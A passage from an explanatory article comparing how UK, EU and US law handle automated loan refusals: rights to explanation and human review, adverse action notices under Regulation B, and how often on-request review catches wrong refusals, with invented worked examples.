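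Simple rules may also fall outside the safeguards. The ICO's view is that a system that only applies a rule set by a person isn't making a decision of its own, and it gives the example of a shop that accepts only certain payment cards. By that reasoning, a rule like Earnest's automatic refusal of some non-citizens might not be covered, even though it excludes people just as firmly as a model does.

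The draft could mean more work for banks on card fraud. An automatic freeze on a bank account can be a significant decision, but a similar decision can matter greatly to one customer and very little to another. The ICO wants a bank to apply the safeguards to all of these customers unless it can tell which ones would be greatly affected. A bank that blocks a card payment can't know whether the customer has another way to pay, so it would need to let anyone whose text reply fails to lift the block reach a person.

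AI agents make explanations harder because the data they use may change with each run. The regulator asked for evidence on this in October 2026 and doubts whether a general explanation before an agent starts work is enough, according to Legal 500's *AI Agents And UK Data Protection Law* (2026). A lending agent that gathers a payslip, searches other records and then refuses a loan might have to tell the customer about new sources as it goes.

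The Act is law, but the ICO's guidance on it was still a draft in March and may change. Mondaq's *The UK ICO's New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code* reports that the ICO planned to publish the final version in the summer, and that a statutory code should follow in 2027. Courts will have to take the code into account, which gives it more force than ordinary guidance. With Parliament's approval, ministers can also make regulations on what counts as meaningful human involvement.

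### Notices of reasons in the United States

Federal law gives a refused borrower the right to know the reasons, but no general right to have a person review the decision. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, a lender normally has 30 days after it receives a complete application to tell her the result. If it refuses, it must either give the specific main reasons or tell her that she has 60 days to ask for them.

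The lender can't just write that the applicant failed to meet its internal standards or reach the required score. It has to give the factors it actually used, even if the applicant might not see how they relate to repayment. The official commentary on Regulation B adds that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant.

The CFPB applied these rules to AI in circulars from 2022 and 2023. It said that lenders can't use a model that is too complex for them to give accurate reasons, and that choosing the closest reason on a sample form may not be enough. The circulars were only guidance, and the bureau has since changed its position on much of fair lending. But the duty to give reasons is in the statute, and it remained in place after the CFPB removed the effects test in 2026.

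Even for a simple scorecard, the lender has some choice about which reasons to give. The commentary accepts more than one method. The lender can compare the applicant's points with the average for people who only just passed, or with the average for all applicants. In this invented example, the two methods give different answers:

| Factor | Her points | Average of those who just passed | Average of all applicants |
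|---|---|---|---|
| Recent income | 20 | 34 | 38 |
| Years at current address | 10 | 22 | 20 |
| Existing debts | 25 | 30 | 40 |
| Account history | 30 | 32 | 35 |

Income is the main reason under both methods, because she is 14 points below those who just passed and 18 below the average applicant. Her next-largest gap is time at her address (12 points) when she is compared with those who just passed, but debts (15 points) when she is compared with the average applicant. If the bank gave only two reasons, it could therefore accurately give the second as either that she had moved too recently or that she owed too much. More complex models leave even more room for choice, because they have no fixed points to compare.

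If the refusal relied on a credit report, a separate law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, requires the lender to name the credit bureau and tell the customer that she can get a free copy of the report and dispute mistakes. A customer could have found one of the duplicated debts in Equifax's files this way, but probably not one of Equifax's wrong scores, because Equifax says the underlying reports were correct.

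States have begun to add rights to human review, but these have had limited effect on banks so far. California's rules on automated decisions, due to apply from 1 January 2027, cover lending. A company can avoid giving customers an opt-out by letting them appeal to a person who can overturn the decision. But California's privacy law exempts personal data covered by the federal financial privacy law, and that exemption covers most of what a bank collects from a loan applicant. Colorado's 2024 AI law included a right to appeal an adverse lending decision, with human review where technically feasible, but legislators postponed the law before it took effect. As passed, it also treated some banks as compliant if their supervisors examined them under comparable AI rules.

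### One refusal in three places

The table shows what happens if the loan bank's model automatically refuses the customer on parental leave.

| | EU | UK | US |
|---|---|---|---|
| May the bank refuse her automatically? | Only under an exception, such as necessity for a contract | Yes, with safeguards and with limits on sensitive data | Yes |
| What must it explain? | That it used automated processing, and on request how it reached the result | The specific decision and what led to it | The main reasons, in the notice or on request |
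| Can she insist on a person? | Yes | Yes | No general federal right |
| When must it answer her request? | Normally within one month | Normally within one month | Within 30 days if she asks for reasons |

In the EU, the bank tells the applicant about the automated assessment and her right to human intervention. She asks for an explanation, learns that her recent income was too low, and sends the letter showing that she returns to full pay in three weeks. A reviewer reads it and approves the loan. In Britain, she should get the explanation when she is refused, so she can send the letter the same day. In both places, the reviewer may still refuse her, and the bank can extend the deadline by two months if the request is complex.

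In the United States, she receives a notice that her income is too low for the amount she requested. She can call the bank and offer the letter, and many lenders would probably look at it, but federal law doesn't require this one to. If it won't, she can reapply after returning to work. Because the model averages four months of income, her score may not recover fully until four months after her return. By then she may have borrowed the money elsewhere at a higher rate.

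### People who never ask

Customers have to act to use any of these rights, and many won't. The ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), a draft assessment of the guidance's effects, notes that people often don't know that a decision was automated, what data it used or how the system reached it. Others don't know how to challenge it. The ICO also found that the individual, rather than the organisation, often bears the consequences of a wrong decision, which weakens the organisation's incentive to encourage complaints.

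There seem to be no public figures on how often refused borrowers ask for a human review, or how often they succeed. According to the ICO, 75% of UK financial firms reported using AI in 2024, and 55% of their AI uses involved some automated decision-making, but only 2% were fully autonomous. The 2% figure suggests that few uses of AI trigger the right to human intervention. But it is a share of uses, not of decisions, and one autonomous lending system can refuse 200,000 people a year.

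Reviewing refusals only on request can leave most wrong refusals uncorrected. The loan bank refuses 800 applicants a day. Suppose 20 of these refusals are wrong and 5% of refused applicants, or 40 people, ask for a review. If people with a good case are no more likely to ask than anyone else, only one of the 20 does. If they are four times as likely to ask, about four do. A reviewer who catches half of those four errors corrects two wrong refusals a day and leaves 18, or 4,500 a year. Even if he could use the customers' letters to correct every error he was shown, about 16 of the 20 people would get no help.

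Reviewing all 800 refusals would correct more of the wrong ones but also add mistakes. At the error rates assumed earlier, reviewers would correct 10 of the 20 wrong refusals and wrongly approve about 23 of the other 780 applicants. If they reviewed only the 40 applicants who ask, they would wrongly approve about one. A right to review on request therefore adds few errors but leaves most wrong refusals in place.

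A bank can use requests for human review to help people who didn't make one. The draft guidance recommends that organisations monitor the results of human reviews, because frequent reversals may point to a fault in the system. If reviewers keep approving applicants who provide letters about parental leave, the bank can look for others whose income dipped in the same way and invite them to apply again.

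The share of requests that end in a reversal would be a poor estimate of the model's error rate, though. If wrongly refused customers are four times as likely to ask for a review, about 9% of requests concern a wrong refusal, compared with 2.5% of all refusals. The bank still needs its random sample of refusals to estimate the error rate. Under the British draft, the sample doesn't count as human intervention, but it may be the only chance that a person will read the file of a customer who doesn't know she can ask for a review.
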